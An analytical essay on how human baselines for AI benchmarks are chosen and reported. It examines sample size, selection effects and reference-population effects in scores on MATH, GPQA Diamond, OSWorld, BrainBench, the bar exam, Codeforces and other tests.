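The PhD student's 40% and the medallist's 90% came from 20 problems across all five difficulty levels. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab used them as human scores on Level 5 alone in an earlier, single-scale version of its forecasts, though its table notes that they cover all levels. The PhD student would probably have scored below 40% on Level 5, while the medallist, who lost points only through arithmetic errors, might have dropped less. If so, the gap on Level 5 would be wider than 50 points. A later section converts the MATH scores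 into training compute.

The lab's scale depends heavily on these two students. On technical benchmarks, its "Skilled Generalist" tier is based on four scores, including the PhD student's 8 out of 20. Its "Top Performer" tier is based on two, the medallist's and that of the top player on another benchmark, GeoBench. The lab projected that AI would reach the upper tier by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. That ten-month interval seems narrow for a target based on two people's scores, one of them from a 20-question test.

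### What one person's score can show

A person's score differs from the average of the group they stand for because of luck with the particular problems and because the person may be better or worse than the group. Testing them on more problems reduces only the luck. If *k* people each answer *n* randomly chosen problems, then

standard error of the group average = √((σ² + *v* ÷ *n*) ÷ *k*)

where σ is the standard deviation of true ability between people, and *v* is the variance of a single right-or-wrong answer, averaged over those people. Raising *n* shrinks one term inside the bracket. Raising *k* shrinks everything.

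The MATH scores give a rough estimate of σ. The six students' scores have a standard deviation of about 19 points, or about 16 after removing the variation expected from luck on 20 problems. The next table uses 16 points for a group that averages 50%.

| People tested | Problems each | Standard error of the group average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 19 points |
| 1 | 200 | 16 points |
| 1 | 5,000 | 16 points |
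| 10 | 20 | 6 points |
| 100 | 20 | 2 points |

At three minutes a problem, one student would need 250 hours to answer all 5,000 test problems, and would improve the estimate by only three points. Ten students could cut the error by two-thirds in a total of ten hours if each answered a different random set of 20 problems. The six MATH participants appear to have shared the same 20 problems, while models answer the full test set. An unusually easy or hard draw would therefore have moved all six human scores together.

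ImageNet shows how a significance test can hide this problem. Russakovsky and colleagues compared the first annotator with GoogLeNet, Google's winning entry in 2014, on the same 1,500 images. GoogLeNet had an error rate of 6.8%, and the annotator's was significantly lower (p = 0.022). The test accounts for chance in the selection of images but not in the selection of the annotator. The second annotator had an error rate of 12.0%, compared with 5.8% for GoogLeNet. Anyone who had tested only the second annotator would have concluded that machines were already better than people.

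One person can still show that a task is possible. Nobody solves 18 of 20 competition problems by accident when the answers aren't multiple choice, so the medallist's score shows that a person can do most of MATH in the time allowed. A low score is much weaker evidence, because tiredness, boredom or a confusing interface can also produce one. A single person is therefore more useful as an expert baseline than as a novice baseline. Even an expert's score is only a minimum for what people can do. The 5.1% error rate on ImageNet showed that at least one person was that accurate, so a classifier with a 4.94% error rate had beaten that person but not necessarily anyone else.

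### OSWorld, MMWorld and VPCT

*OSWorld* (2024) tests whether AI agents can operate a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. Its 369 tasks use ordinary programs such as a web browser, a spreadsheet and an image editor. The human testers were computer science students with basic computer skills who had never seen the tasks or the software. They completed 72.36% of the tasks, with a median time of just under two minutes, while the best model in the paper completed 12.24%. Under the same set-up, testers completed 88% of 100 tasks from WebArena, an older benchmark confined to websites.

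The paper's section on human performance doesn't give the number of students. The score equals 267 out of 369, which suggests that each task counted once. If so, chance variation across tasks alone gives the score a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points.

Some claims about human-level AI rest on much smaller margins. *Scaling Agents for Computer Use* (2025) reports that its agent surpassed human performance with a score of 72.6%, a lead of 0.24 points, or less than one task. The agent was tested on 361 tasks, while the students were tested on 369. If the students solved six of the eight extra tasks, in line with their average, they scored 72.3% on the other 361. If they solved only four, they scored 72.9%, which is higher than the agent's score. The agent also had an advantage because its developers ran it several times on each task and used a separate judging step to choose among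 the results.

By July 2026, the best agents had a clear lead over the students. *Desktop-Delta Bench* (2026) reports that they exceeded 85% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the benchmark, and *cua-speedrun* (2026) notes that several developers have reported above-human scores there. A 13-point lead is too large for luck with the tasks to explain. However, the students took the original version, and may have failed some tasks because of faults that developers have since fixed. "Above human" here also means above students who were using the programs for the first time. Someone who works in a spreadsheet every day would presumably do better on the spreadsheet tasks.

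*MMWorld*, a benchmark of questions about videos, is unusual in having both student and crowdworker scores. Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2024) recruited students on campus to answer questions about a subset of 75 videos. The students scored 43.8%, behind OpenAI's GPT-4V at 48.8% and Google's Gemini Pro at 48.1%. They did worse than GPT-4V in business (60% to 89%) but better on physical tasks such as assembling furniture (56% to 38%). Feng and colleagues describe the students as mostly non-experts and attribute the low average to the specialised knowledge that many questions require.

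They also collected three sets of answers from Mechanical Turk workers, who earned $0.20 per assignment and needed more than 1,000 completed tasks with an approval rate above 95%. The three sets scored 33%, 38% and 35%, compared with 26% for random guessing. The students' lead of more than eight points probably doesn't come from an easier subset, because GPT-4V and Gemini Pro both scored about three points lower on the students' videos than on the full set. On the invented four-option curve from the first section, using the students instead of the workers as novices would narrow the human range by about 1.4 OOMs. A fair comparison would give both groups the same questions, as some experiments in a later section do.

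VPCT, which asks where a ball in a picture will land, has the smallest of these samples. Three volunteers all got every question right, and the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists the 100% score under "Average Human". Three perfect scores are weak evidence about the average person, because even if only 37% of people could get a perfect score, three people chosen at random would all do so one time in twenty. Volunteers are also not a random sample. The lab excludes VPCT and other tests that are easy for people from its main analysis. When it included them, its "Average Human" tier came out above "Domain Expert", because ordinary people had mostly taken tests that are easy for people and hard for AI, while experts had taken difficult science tests.

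### The case for and against students

Some tasks are hard to run without convenience samples. The first ImageNet annotator labelled 2,000 images including practice, or about 33 hours of work at the average pace, and few people would do this carefully for a crowdworker's fee. OSWorld's testers worked inside a full desktop system, where some tasks took 15 minutes or more. Having testers nearby also helps developers fix the benchmark. OSWorld's developers fixed faulty tasks found during human testing, as part of checks that took more than 400 hours. Supervised students are also less likely than anonymous workers to paste the questions into a chatbot.

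Supervision only helps if the rules exclude AI. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests whether language models can build and improve AI agents. Two people attempted each task within a soft four-hour limit, and they could use Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that powered the agent they were compared with. The agent scored below the stronger of the two people on most tasks. This shows that a person with Claude can beat Claude alone, but it doesn't provide a baseline for unaided people.

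The main objection to students is that they are novices only in the subject. They have passed entrance exams, are used to working under time pressure, and know how to eliminate wrong answers and when to move on. MATH's weakest participant disliked mathematics but had been admitted to a doctorate in computer science, which requires a good deal of it. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, most MATH problems need techniques beyond the standard school curriculum, so a randomly chosen adult would very likely solve fewer than 8 of the 20. If members of the public averaged 10%, the gap to the medallist would be 80 points instead of 50.

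Convenience samples can also set the expert baseline too low. A developer who knows no specialists may train a colleague instead, as with ImageNet, where the "expert" still confused dog breeds. Setting the novice baseline too high or the expert baseline too low narrows the human range. MATH avoided a low expert baseline because its developers could find an olympiad gold medallist to take the test. Another research group with the same budget might have had to settle for a student who likes mathematics and scores 75%.

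## Specialists, and PhD holders tested outside their field

Some benchmarks use PhD holders from other fields as novices and specialists in the field as experts, so even their novice baseline is well above student level. The best-known example is GPQA, a set of four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote to be hard to answer even with a web search.

### GPQA Diamond's three human scores

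GPQA tested both specialists and PhD holders from other fields on its questions. The out-of-field PhDs could search the web, had an incentive to do well and spent more than half an hour per question on average.

AI companies usually report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. The human scores on Diamond in the table come from a list of human baselines that the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab compiled for its forecasts.

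| People tested | Questions | Score |
|---|---|---|
| In-field specialists | Larger GPQA collection | 65% |
| Out-of-field PhDs | Larger GPQA collection | 34% |
| In-field specialists | Diamond | 81.2% |
| Out-of-field PhDs | Diamond | 21.9% |
| PhD-level experts recruited separately by OpenAI | Diamond | 69.7% |

On Diamond, the out-of-field PhDs scored below the 25% expected from random guessing. The more likely cause is how the developers chose the questions. They favoured questions that the specialists got right and most of the out-of-field PhDs got wrong, then used the same answers to calculate both groups' scores. Chance could also explain the low score but probably doesn't, because with three people answering each question, a group guessing at random would typically score within two points of 25%.

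For example, suppose two specialists and three out-of-field PhDs answer every question, and each specialist has a 65% chance of being right on every question while each out-of-field PhD has a 34% chance. The developers then discard every question that both specialists miss and every question that two or more of the out-of-field PhDs get right. On the remaining questions, the specialists score 74% and the out-of-field PhDs 20%. The gap has grown from 31 points to 54, although no one's knowledge has changed. GPQA's actual rule was more complicated, but it also widened the gap, which is 59 points on Diamond.

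Filtering also has a legitimate purpose, because a question that both specialists miss may have a wrong answer key, and one that people from other fields solve may have an answer that is easy to look up. Specialists may therefore really do better on Diamond than on the larger collection. Testing new people on the finished subset would separate the two effects, since their answers had no part in choosing the questions.

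OpenAI did this with its own PhD-level experts, who scored 69.7%, or 11.5 points below the original specialists. At the slope Epoch AI measured, that difference corresponds to about one order of magnitude of training compute. Selection may explain only part of the drop, because OpenAI's recruits may also have differed in ability, pay or time allowed. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's list has no second group of out-of-field PhDs, so it provides no similar check on the lower score. In the simple example, new out-of-field PhDs would score 34% on the filtered questions, not 20%.

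The 21.9% also doesn't measure how much a doctorate in another field helps. An adult with no scientific training would presumably guess and score about 25%. The filter removed many of the questions on which general scientific training was useful, so it would be hard to tell these adults from out-of-field PhD holders by their Diamond scores.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab nevertheless places the 21.9% in its "Skilled Generalist" tier. The same tier includes the 96.8% scored on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, by annotators who had at least a bachelor's degree and had passed a qualification exam. The lab also files both the original specialists and OpenAI's recruits under "Domain Expert", although the specialists' answers shaped the test and the recruits only took it afterwards.

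### How finely to divide experts

A doctorate in the right field covers a wide range of people. The lab acknowledges that separating, say, a second-year doctoral student from a senior researcher would be useful, but finds too little consistently labelled data to do so. Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) collected some data of this kind in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*. Their benchmark, BrainBench, shows two versions of a neuroscience abstract, the original and one with altered results, for example with "increases" changed to "decreases". The test-taker has to pick the original, so guessing would score 50% on average.

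Luo and colleagues recruited 202 neuroscientists through social media and an email newsletter and didn't pay them. They excluded 31, for reasons that included failing two attention checks, never using the rating sliders and admitting to cheating. The remaining 171 were 51 doctoral students, 43 postdoctoral researchers, 43 faculty or academic staff, 18 predoctoral students, 12 research scientists and four others. They averaged ten years' experience in neuroscience.

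The neuroscientists picked the right abstract 63.4% of the time. They also rated their expertise on each abstract using a sliding scale. When Luo and colleagues kept only the answers with the top fifth of expertise ratings, accuracy rose to 66.2%. The 15 language models in the main comparison averaged 81.4%.

The 2.8-point gain is too small to show that the self-rated experts were better. Each participant judged six abstracts from the main set, so there were about 1,000 answers in total and about 200 from the top fifth. A score based on 200 answers has a standard error of more than three points. Confidence predicted accuracy better than self-rated expertise did, as participants were clearly more accurate on the abstracts they felt sure about.

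Each participant's abstracts came from anywhere in neuroscience, including behaviour, brain circuits, disease, development and cell biology. A researcher who studies memory in people might have had to predict the result of an experiment on the molecules inside a neuron. By GPQA's standard this researcher is an in-field specialist, but a cell biologist would consider them an outsider. Whether someone counts as in-field therefore depends on how narrowly the developers define the field.

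BrainBench also shows that a specialist score can depend only weakly on training compute. Luo and colleagues trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 on neuroscience papers alone, and it scored 63%, about the same as the neuroscientists. By the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token, the training took around 4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly a nine-millionth of the compute used to train Llama 3.1-405B. Among general-purpose models, those with 7 billion parameters did about as well as much larger ones. A scaling curve fitted to those models would be nearly flat, so dividing even a two-point difference between groups of neuroscientists by its slope would give a very large width.

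### SciPredict's matched experts

Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) tried to match each question in *SciPredict* to the right specialist, whereas BrainBench drew abstracts at random. SciPredict's 405 tasks are based on experiments in physics, chemistry and biology published after March 2025. The test-taker reads how an experiment was set up and predicts the result by choosing an option, writing an explanation or giving a number. Human experts got about 20% right, and the 15 models scored between 14% and 26%.

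The human baseline came from experts who had not written the tasks. Of these, 74.4% had doctorates, 17.9% master's degrees and 7.7% bachelor's degrees. The percentages that Sehwag and colleagues give for degrees and disciplines are all consistent with a group of 39 people, which would include only seven physicists for nine subfields of physics. The experts scored 26% in physics (26 of 100 tasks), 23.15% in biology (47 of 203) and 8.82% in chemistry (9 of 102), which is consistent with one answer per task.

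If that reconstruction is right, each task's human baseline is one person's attempt. Even if chance were the only source of error, the chemists' true success rate could then be anywhere between about 4% and 16%.

Sehwag and colleagues write that experts answered questions within their area of active research, but their list of the experts' specialities for each subfield suggests a looser match. It includes zoology under quantum and atomic physics, software engineering under immunology, and digital technologies in education under organic chemistry. Some of these people may have had a second speciality that the list doesn't show. But the label "matched expert" covers anyone from a researcher who runs similar experiments to a scientist from a neighbouring department.

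The experts' 20% accuracy also depends heavily on which experiments are in the test. They rated how feasible it was to predict each result without doing the experiment, and were right about 5% of the time on the tasks they rated least feasible and about 80% of the time on those they rated most feasible. A developer who kept only the most feasible tasks could publish an expert baseline four times as high with the same people. The models scored about 20% whatever rating they gave a task.

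Guessing may account for part of the score. Two-fifths of the tasks are multiple choice with three or four options, so a person who guessed on those and failed all the others would get 10% to 13% overall, or less if some questions have more than one correct option. The models range from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-5.2, but their scores span only 12 points. As on BrainBench, such a narrow range would make it hard to convert a score gap between two groups of people into a difference in training compute.

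### Virologists on their own specialities

SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, built the Virology Capabilities Test to measure whether AI models can troubleshoot virology lab problems. Its human experts were matched to questions more closely, with each virologist answering questions chosen for their own speciality. Their average score was about 22%.

The novices on GPQA Diamond, PhDs tested outside their field, scored 21.9%, almost the same as the virologists' 22% on the virology test. The formats differ, though, and the virologists did much better relative to chance. A GPQA question has one right answer out of four, so guessing would score about 25%, slightly more than the novices did. In the recommended version of the virology test, the test-taker must identify every correct statement in a list, with no credit for a partly correct set. If a question had five statements, there would be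 31 possible answers and a guesser would have about a 3% chance, well below the virologists' score.

The virology test also has an easier version, in which the test-taker picks a single correct answer. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) reports that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models both scored 59% on this version, but 35% and 44% respectively on the harder, recommended version. The virologists took the harder version and scored 22%, so the fair comparison is with o3's 44%, twice their score. Comparing their score with 59% makes o3's lead look much larger, and the single-answer scores don't show o3's improvement over o1.

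The virologists' low score doesn't mean they were poor virologists, because practical laboratory problems often depend on details that a researcher learns only by using a particular method, and virologists use different methods. A different selection of questions would give a different expert baseline, as it would on SciPredict. The specialists' score also can't replace the experiments that gave virology questions to novices, which a later section covers.

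### FrontierMath's teams

FrontierMath is a set of original mathematics problems, many of which would take specialists hours or days. In 2025, its developers held a contest for about 40 exceptional mathematics undergraduates and subject-matter experts. They worked in eight teams for four and a half hours and could use the internet. The average team solved about 19% of the contest problems. Together, the teams solved 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved.

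The gap between 19% and 35% comes entirely from the aggregation rule, since the people, problems and time limit are the same. If each team had an independent 19% chance of solving each problem, the eight teams would together have solved about 81%. The actual total was lower because the teams mostly solved the same problems, and many others went unsolved in the time available.

The 35% would also have been higher with more teams or a longer contest, since an extra team can add to the total but never lower it. It isn't the score of any individual or team. A model that gets one attempt per problem is best compared with the 19%, which is itself the score of a team of four or five people. A model credited with its best result over many attempts is more comparable to the 35%.

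The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab uses the 35% as a score for a "Committee of Domain Experts", although some participants were undergraduates and the eight teams never pooled their answers. The only other technical benchmark that contributes to that tier is PRBench Finance, a test built from professional finance tasks. Its 79.6% is the rate at which human experts agreed with each other, not a score on the test.

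Those two figures helped set the tier at 2.97 on the lab's single-scale index, above GPT-5's 2.81. The lab concluded that frontier models were approaching expert committees but had not yet matched them. Using the average team's 19% would have lowered the tier, perhaps enough to reverse that conclusion for GPT-5, which was only 0.16 below it.

### Professionals on long tasks

For work that takes hours or days, developers usually hire professionals. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI capabilities, pays skilled workers to complete tasks in areas such as software engineering and machine learning, and uses the time they take as the length of each task. It defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

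METR's human baseline is the time people take to complete a task, not the percentage they get right, but it still depends on who METR hired. If METR had timed workers who needed twice as long for everything, every model's time horizon would double without any change in the models. A specialist who already knew the codebase would probably be much faster than a competent newcomer to it, so timing such specialists would shorten the horizons.

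Few of the longest tasks have measured human times, because one attempt at a 16-hour task takes two working days and the person may not finish. METR therefore relies on estimated times for most of these tasks. This makes the human times least certain for the longest tasks, which matters most when evaluating the strongest models because they already complete most of the short ones.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) paid for much more preparation in *TasteVal*. The benchmark tests "experimental taste" in AI research, the ability to choose useful experiments and interpret the results. It has eight open-ended tasks, such as selecting training data or improving a language model. The test-taker designs the experiments, and a separate AI model, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt ends after 40 hours on a high-end Nvidia processor or 120 hours in total.

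Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 researchers with direct research experience in their task's topic who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent between 4 and 16 paid hours reading about the field and writing a short literature review, knowing only a high-level summary of the problem. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but they could use the coding model in the same way as the AI systems under test.

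At least two researchers attempted each task, and the best attempt became the expert baseline, which favours the human side. If attempts at a task follow a bell curve, the best of two is typically about 0.6 standard deviations above the average attempt, and the best of three about 0.8. A task with more attempts therefore tends to have a higher baseline, even if the researchers are no better. Jaffe and Sherburn note that their results depend on the skill of the people they recruited.

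TasteVal compares models with the best researcher using a compute multiplier. If the best researcher needs 20 hours of computing to reach a certain result and a model needs 10, the model's multiplier is 2. The strongest model tested, Claude Opus 5.5, has a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. The multiplier is based on the compute the test-taker uses for experiments during the task, not the training compute used to measure the width of the human range, so a multiplier of 10 does not mean a width of one order of magnitude.

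The human attempts also cost an average of $9,123 each, compared with $282 for an attempt by Opus 5.5. Most of the human cost was pay, at $119 an hour, which implies around 75 hours of work per attempt. A second group of 24 less experienced people might cost less per hour, but the total would still be tens of thousands of dollars, and they might produce nothing that could be scored.

TasteVal's "naive baseline" is a deliberately weak submission that Jaffe and Sherburn made for each task and expected any serious attempt to beat. It can be mistaken for a novice score because the performance scale sets it at 0 and the best researcher at 1. A beginner in AI research could score above 0, or below it by breaking something that worked, so the distance from 0 to 1 isn't a range of human skill.

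METR's timed tasks also lack a separate group of novices, so neither test can measure the width of the range from novice to expert without testing a second group. If, for example, first-year doctoral students needed ten times as much experimental compute as TasteVal's best researchers, their multiplier would be 0.1. Jaffe and Sherburn estimate that the best models' multiplier has doubled every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would take about ten months to go from the students' level to the researchers'. Converting this gap into training compute would also require knowing how the multiplier changes with the compute used to train each model.

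### What STREAM asks of developers

Readers can make corrections like these only if developers describe the people they tested. The *STREAM (ChemBio)* reporting standard contains 28 criteria in six categories and was developed in consultation with 23 experts from government, academia, civil society and AI companies.

Besides recruitment and testing conditions, developers should report any differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or impractical and provide another point of comparison. Most criteria have a minimum requirement and a stricter one for full credit.

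The requirement to report differences between the two tests would cover the mismatch in the virology scores. STREAM also has a rule that developers should flag changes to a benchmark's recommended scoring or format, which would apply to a company that ran the single-answer version of the virology test but quoted the virologists' result from the other version.

Reed and colleagues checked three reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard: OpenAI's on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two analysts independently rated most of the tests, the team settled disagreements, and the three companies could object before the ratings became final. All three analysts had helped to write STREAM, so this wasn't an outside test of the standard. The reports also predate STREAM, so the companies could not have known the criteria in advance.

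No report did well throughout. On its best-documented test, the o3 report met 11 of 20 applicable criteria at least in part, the Claude report 11 of 23, and the Gemini report 5 of 19. Across all the tests, 16 of the 23 criteria assessed were partly met by at least one report, and eight were fully met by at least one. Developers could therefore improve their reports considerably by copying each other's best practices.

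The o3, Claude and Gemini reports all included some version of the virology test, but only the first two gave human scores for it. The Gemini report compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but couldn't tell whether it had reached the level of a specialist.

Reed and colleagues redrew the Gemini results with human expert scores from other publications. Gemini 2.5 Pro outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. On the virology test, the redrawn chart compares the model's score on the easier version with the virologists' score on the harder one. Reed and colleagues state this in the caption, but a reader who looks only at the bars will overestimate the model's lead.

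*STREAM (ChemBio)* explicitly rates the quality of reporting, not the quality of the test, so a fully described human baseline can still be a poor one. A developer could meet its criteria for human participants by testing three volunteers and describing them fully. Another could test a large, well-chosen group of specialists and fail the criteria because it didn't report how it recruited them.

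## Exam candidates and contest entrants

For some human baselines, developers compare a model's result with scores that people have already earned in an exam or a contest, so they don't need to recruit anyone. These records can cover thousands of people who had a licence, a university place or a prize at stake. But the developers didn't choose who took part, and they often know only the participants' total scores.

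### MMLU's inferred experts

Hendrycks and colleagues estimated the 89.8% expert score on MMLU, a 57-subject exam, without having a group of experts take it. Crowdworkers who took the exam scored 34.5%. For subjects whose questions came from a real exam, the expert estimate was the share of questions that a 95th-percentile candidate answers correctly. Where they had no such data, they made an "educated guess". They give the example of the US medical licensing exam, on which the 95th-percentile candidate scores around 87%. Practice questions for that exam make up MMLU's Professional Medicine task.

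The paragraph that introduces the 89.8% doesn't give the number of subjects whose accuracy was guessed. Some questions came from undergraduate courses, some were written for readers of Oxford University Press books, and the moral scenarios came from another AI dataset, so exam statistics for these probably didn't exist. If half of the subjects' figures were guesses that averaged five points too high, the true figure would be 87.3%. On the invented four-option curve from the first section, this would narrow the human range by about half an order of magnitude.

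The kind of expert behind the 89.8% figure also changes from subject to subject. In Professional Medicine, the expert is an outstanding candidate for a medical licence. In High School Psychology, where the questions resemble those of an exam for American school pupils, the expert would be an outstanding pupil. Nobody is at the 95th percentile in all 57 subjects, so the figure represents an imaginary panel with a different member for each subject.

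The two ends of MMLU's human range also use different statistics. The crowdworkers' 34.5% is the group's overall accuracy, while the 89.8% is a score only one candidate in twenty beats. The average medical candidate would score below 87%, and using averages at both ends would narrow the range.

### GPT-4 and the bar exam

A percentile is the share of a reference population that scores lower, so the same score can have different percentiles in different populations. The best-documented case is the Uniform Bar Exam, which many US states use to license lawyers. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reports that GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated version, at about the 90th percentile, and that GPT-3.5, the previous model, scored 213, at about the 10th.

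Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, tried to find out how OpenAI had arrived at the 90th percentile for GPT-4. OpenAI explained how it had calculated most of its exam percentiles but not this one, and the body that writes the exam doesn't publish percentiles for total scores. The only lead was a footnote mentioning a percentile chart from "a recent exam administration", in an early draft by the researchers who ran the simulated exam. The most prominent such charts come from Illinois, and the one for February 2019 puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile, so it or a similar chart is probably the source.

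Candidates can take the bar exam in July or February, and most February candidates have already failed it. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeaters. In February 2023, 35% of the state's repeaters passed, compared with 62% of first-time candidates. The median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 in February and 282 in July. GPT-4's score of 298 falls to about the 68th percentile when compared with July candidates.

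The July group also includes repeaters, who make up about 23% of candidates nationally. Martínez therefore estimated how first-time candidates score, assuming that their scores follow a bell curve. First-timers average 143.8 on the multiple-choice half, and examiners scale the written half to match, so he put their average total at 287.6. He derived the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate. In his results, 31% of first-timers fall below 270, which places 270 half a standard deviation below the average and implies a standard deviation of about 35 points ((287.6 − 270) ÷ 0.5). GPT-4's score is 10.4 points, or 0.3 standard deviations, above the average, which puts it at the 62nd percentile of first-timers.

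To compare GPT-4 with people who had qualified, Martínez removed everyone below 270, the most common pass mark. He puts GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile of this group in his abstract and discussion, but at the 45th in his results section and summary table. The 45th is almost certainly right for GPT-4's score of 298. When his bell curve is cut off at 270, 45% of the remaining group falls below 298, and in his conversion table the 48th percentile corresponds to a score of 300.

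The table converts each percentile to standard deviations above or below the middle of a bell curve. It also gives the scores of the median and 90th-percentile members of each group, partly interpolated from Martínez's figures.

| Reference population | Percentile of 298 | In standard deviations | Median score | 90th-percentile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February candidates, Illinois | about 90th | 1.28 | 264 | 300 |
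| July candidates, Illinois | 68th | 0.47 | 282 | 320 |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 0.31 | 288 | about 333 |
| Candidates who passed | 45th | −0.13 | about 301 | 340 |

GPT-4's relative position at 298 points therefore varies by 1.4 standard deviations depending on the comparison group. With the rounder figures in Martínez's abstract, the 69th and 48th percentiles, the last three values become 0.50, 0.31 and −0.05, and the total shift is 1.3. The conversion is least accurate for those who passed, because their scores are cut off at the lower end and don't follow a bell curve. On Martínez's assumptions, those who passed average about 305 points with a standard deviation of 24, so GPT-4 is about 0.3 standard deviations below their average, not 0.13.

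If an analyst takes the median candidate as the novice and the 90th-percentile candidate as the expert, the human range is 36 to 45 points wide in all four groups (see the last two columns of the table). Changing the group mostly moves both ends of the range together. But if the novice is the median February candidate and the expert is at the 90th percentile of those who passed, the range is 76 points, about twice as wide. An analyst can easily mix reference populations in this way when the percentiles come from different charts.

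GPT-4's standing drops most on the written half. Its essay score of 140 is at the 69th percentile of February candidates, the 48th of July candidates, the 42nd of first-timers and the 15th of those who passed. On the multiple-choice questions, GPT-4 is at the 69th percentile of those who passed. Martínez argues that essays are closer to what lawyers do at work, so a range based on multiple-choice questions alone would overstate the model's ability.

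Eric Martínez reproduced GPT-4's multiple-choice accuracy on the bar exam almost exactly, at 75.6% compared with the original 75.7%, but he doubts the essay marks. The lawyers who graded the essays used no official marking guide. They compared GPT-4's answers with good answers published by Maryland, but the marks those published answers received are unknown. If GPT-4's true essay score were nine points lower, it would be at the 24th percentile of first-time test takers and below the 5th percentile of those who passed.

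The right comparison group depends on the claim. According to Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests*, Martínez considers first-time candidates the most accurate group in general, but thinks comparisons with working lawyers should use candidates who passed. Candidates have little reason to aim much above the pass mark, so even the passing group's scores may understate how well lawyers could do if they aimed for the highest possible score. None of the four groups represents novices in the ordinary sense, because almost all bar candidates have studied law for years. A member of the public would presumably score far below the February median.

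### Percentiles on other exams

When a reference population is narrow, a small difference in score can become a large difference in percentile. *GPT-4 to GPT-3.5* (2023) compares the two models on the exam that American plastic surgeons take during their training. GPT-3.5 answered 51% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 78%, which put them at the 3rd and 97th percentiles of the 1,255 trainees who took the exam. The 27-point gap therefore spans almost four standard deviations of about seven points each, whereas the standard deviation estimated earlier for the six students who took MATH was about 16 points. The trainees probably score so much alike because they have similar medical backgrounds and prepare for the same exam. Because the sample is large, the percentile of a score near the median has a sampling error of only about 1.4 percentage points, but the sample doesn't show how people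 outside plastic surgery would score.

Some percentiles also rest on incomplete scores. *Have LLMs Advanced Enough?* (2023) tested GPT-4 on the 2023 JEE Advanced, an entrance exam for India's leading engineering institutes, but left out the 37 of its 102 questions that used images. GPT-4 earned 49 of the remaining 229 marks. The researchers assumed that it would have done equally well on the image questions and scaled its score to 77 out of 360, which falls between the 80th and 90th percentiles. If the missing questions had counted as zero, its 49 out of 360 would have fallen short of the roughly 70 marks needed to reach the top 20%. A high percentile is also weak evidence of mastery here, since a candidate could reach the top fifth with about a fifth of the marks.

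Other exams are too easy to separate the strongest candidates. A model with the highest mark on the Advanced Placement biology exam, which American high school students take, could fall anywhere from the 85th to the 100th percentile, because 15% of candidates get that mark. OpenAI plotted the lower end of such ranges, which is cautious when judging a model but would set a low bar for an expert baseline.

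### Why contest entrants are a special group

Many people take exams because a career or degree requires it, but contest entrants choose to compete, usually because they are good at the subject and enjoy it. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) describes recent users of Codeforces, a website that runs programming contests, as "a small and selected subset of all programmers". The median entrant therefore programs far better than the median adult, since most adults can't program.

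Self-selection also narrows the range of skill among entrants. Suppose that a skill follows a bell curve among adults and that only the top 5% enter a contest. The median entrant is then 1.96 standard deviations above the average adult, and the entrant at the 90th percentile is 2.58 above. The gap between them is 0.62 standard deviations, but an analyst who treated the entrants as the whole population would put it at 1.28. An analyst who drew both the novice and expert baselines from the entrants would miss most of the range of adult skill.

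Some contests filter people more than once. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), whose problems developers often use to test AI models, admits only students who did well on an earlier contest, the AMC 10 or AMC 12. Its median score therefore describes the best of those who chose to compete. GPT-4's results on the two earlier contests show how unreliable a single short test can be. It scored 60 out of 150 on the AMC 12, which OpenAI put between the 45th and 66th percentiles. On the AMC 10, which is for younger pupils, it scored 30, between the 6th and 12th percentiles. OpenAI extrapolated both ranges because the organisers hadn't yet published that year's figures.

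Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, gives medals according to teams' final rank. In contests with at least 1,000 teams, bronze medals go down to the top 10%, but in contests with fewer than 100 teams they go down to the top 40%. The cutoff for "bronze level" can therefore be the 90th percentile of teams or the 60th. Reports that use medals as human baselines should give the number of teams in each contest, and ideally how seriously the teams competed.

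OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) compares o1-ioi with two groups of human contestants. o1-ioi was a version of o1 with extra training for the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils selected by their countries. OpenAI estimated its rating on the contest site Codeforces at 2214, in the 98th percentile of competitors there. At the 2024 IOI, it scored 213 of 600 points, in the 49th percentile of contestants.

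The two results differ in problems and contest limits as well as entrants. IOI contestants may submit up to 50 solutions per problem, so o1-ioi generated 10,000 candidates for each subtask and used a selection procedure to pick which to submit. If it had picked 50 at random, it would have averaged 156 points. With 10,000 submissions allowed, it would have scored 362, just above the gold-medal threshold. No human contestant could use that many submissions, so only its score of 213 under the 50-submission limit is comparable with human scores.

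### How Codeforces ratings work

Codeforces doesn't give entrants a percentage score. It gives each of them a rating in the style of chess's Elo system, which predicts who will finish ahead of whom. If contestants *A* and *B* have ratings *R_A* and *R_B*, then

probability that *A* finishes ahead of *B* = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((*R_B* − *R_A*) ÷ 400))

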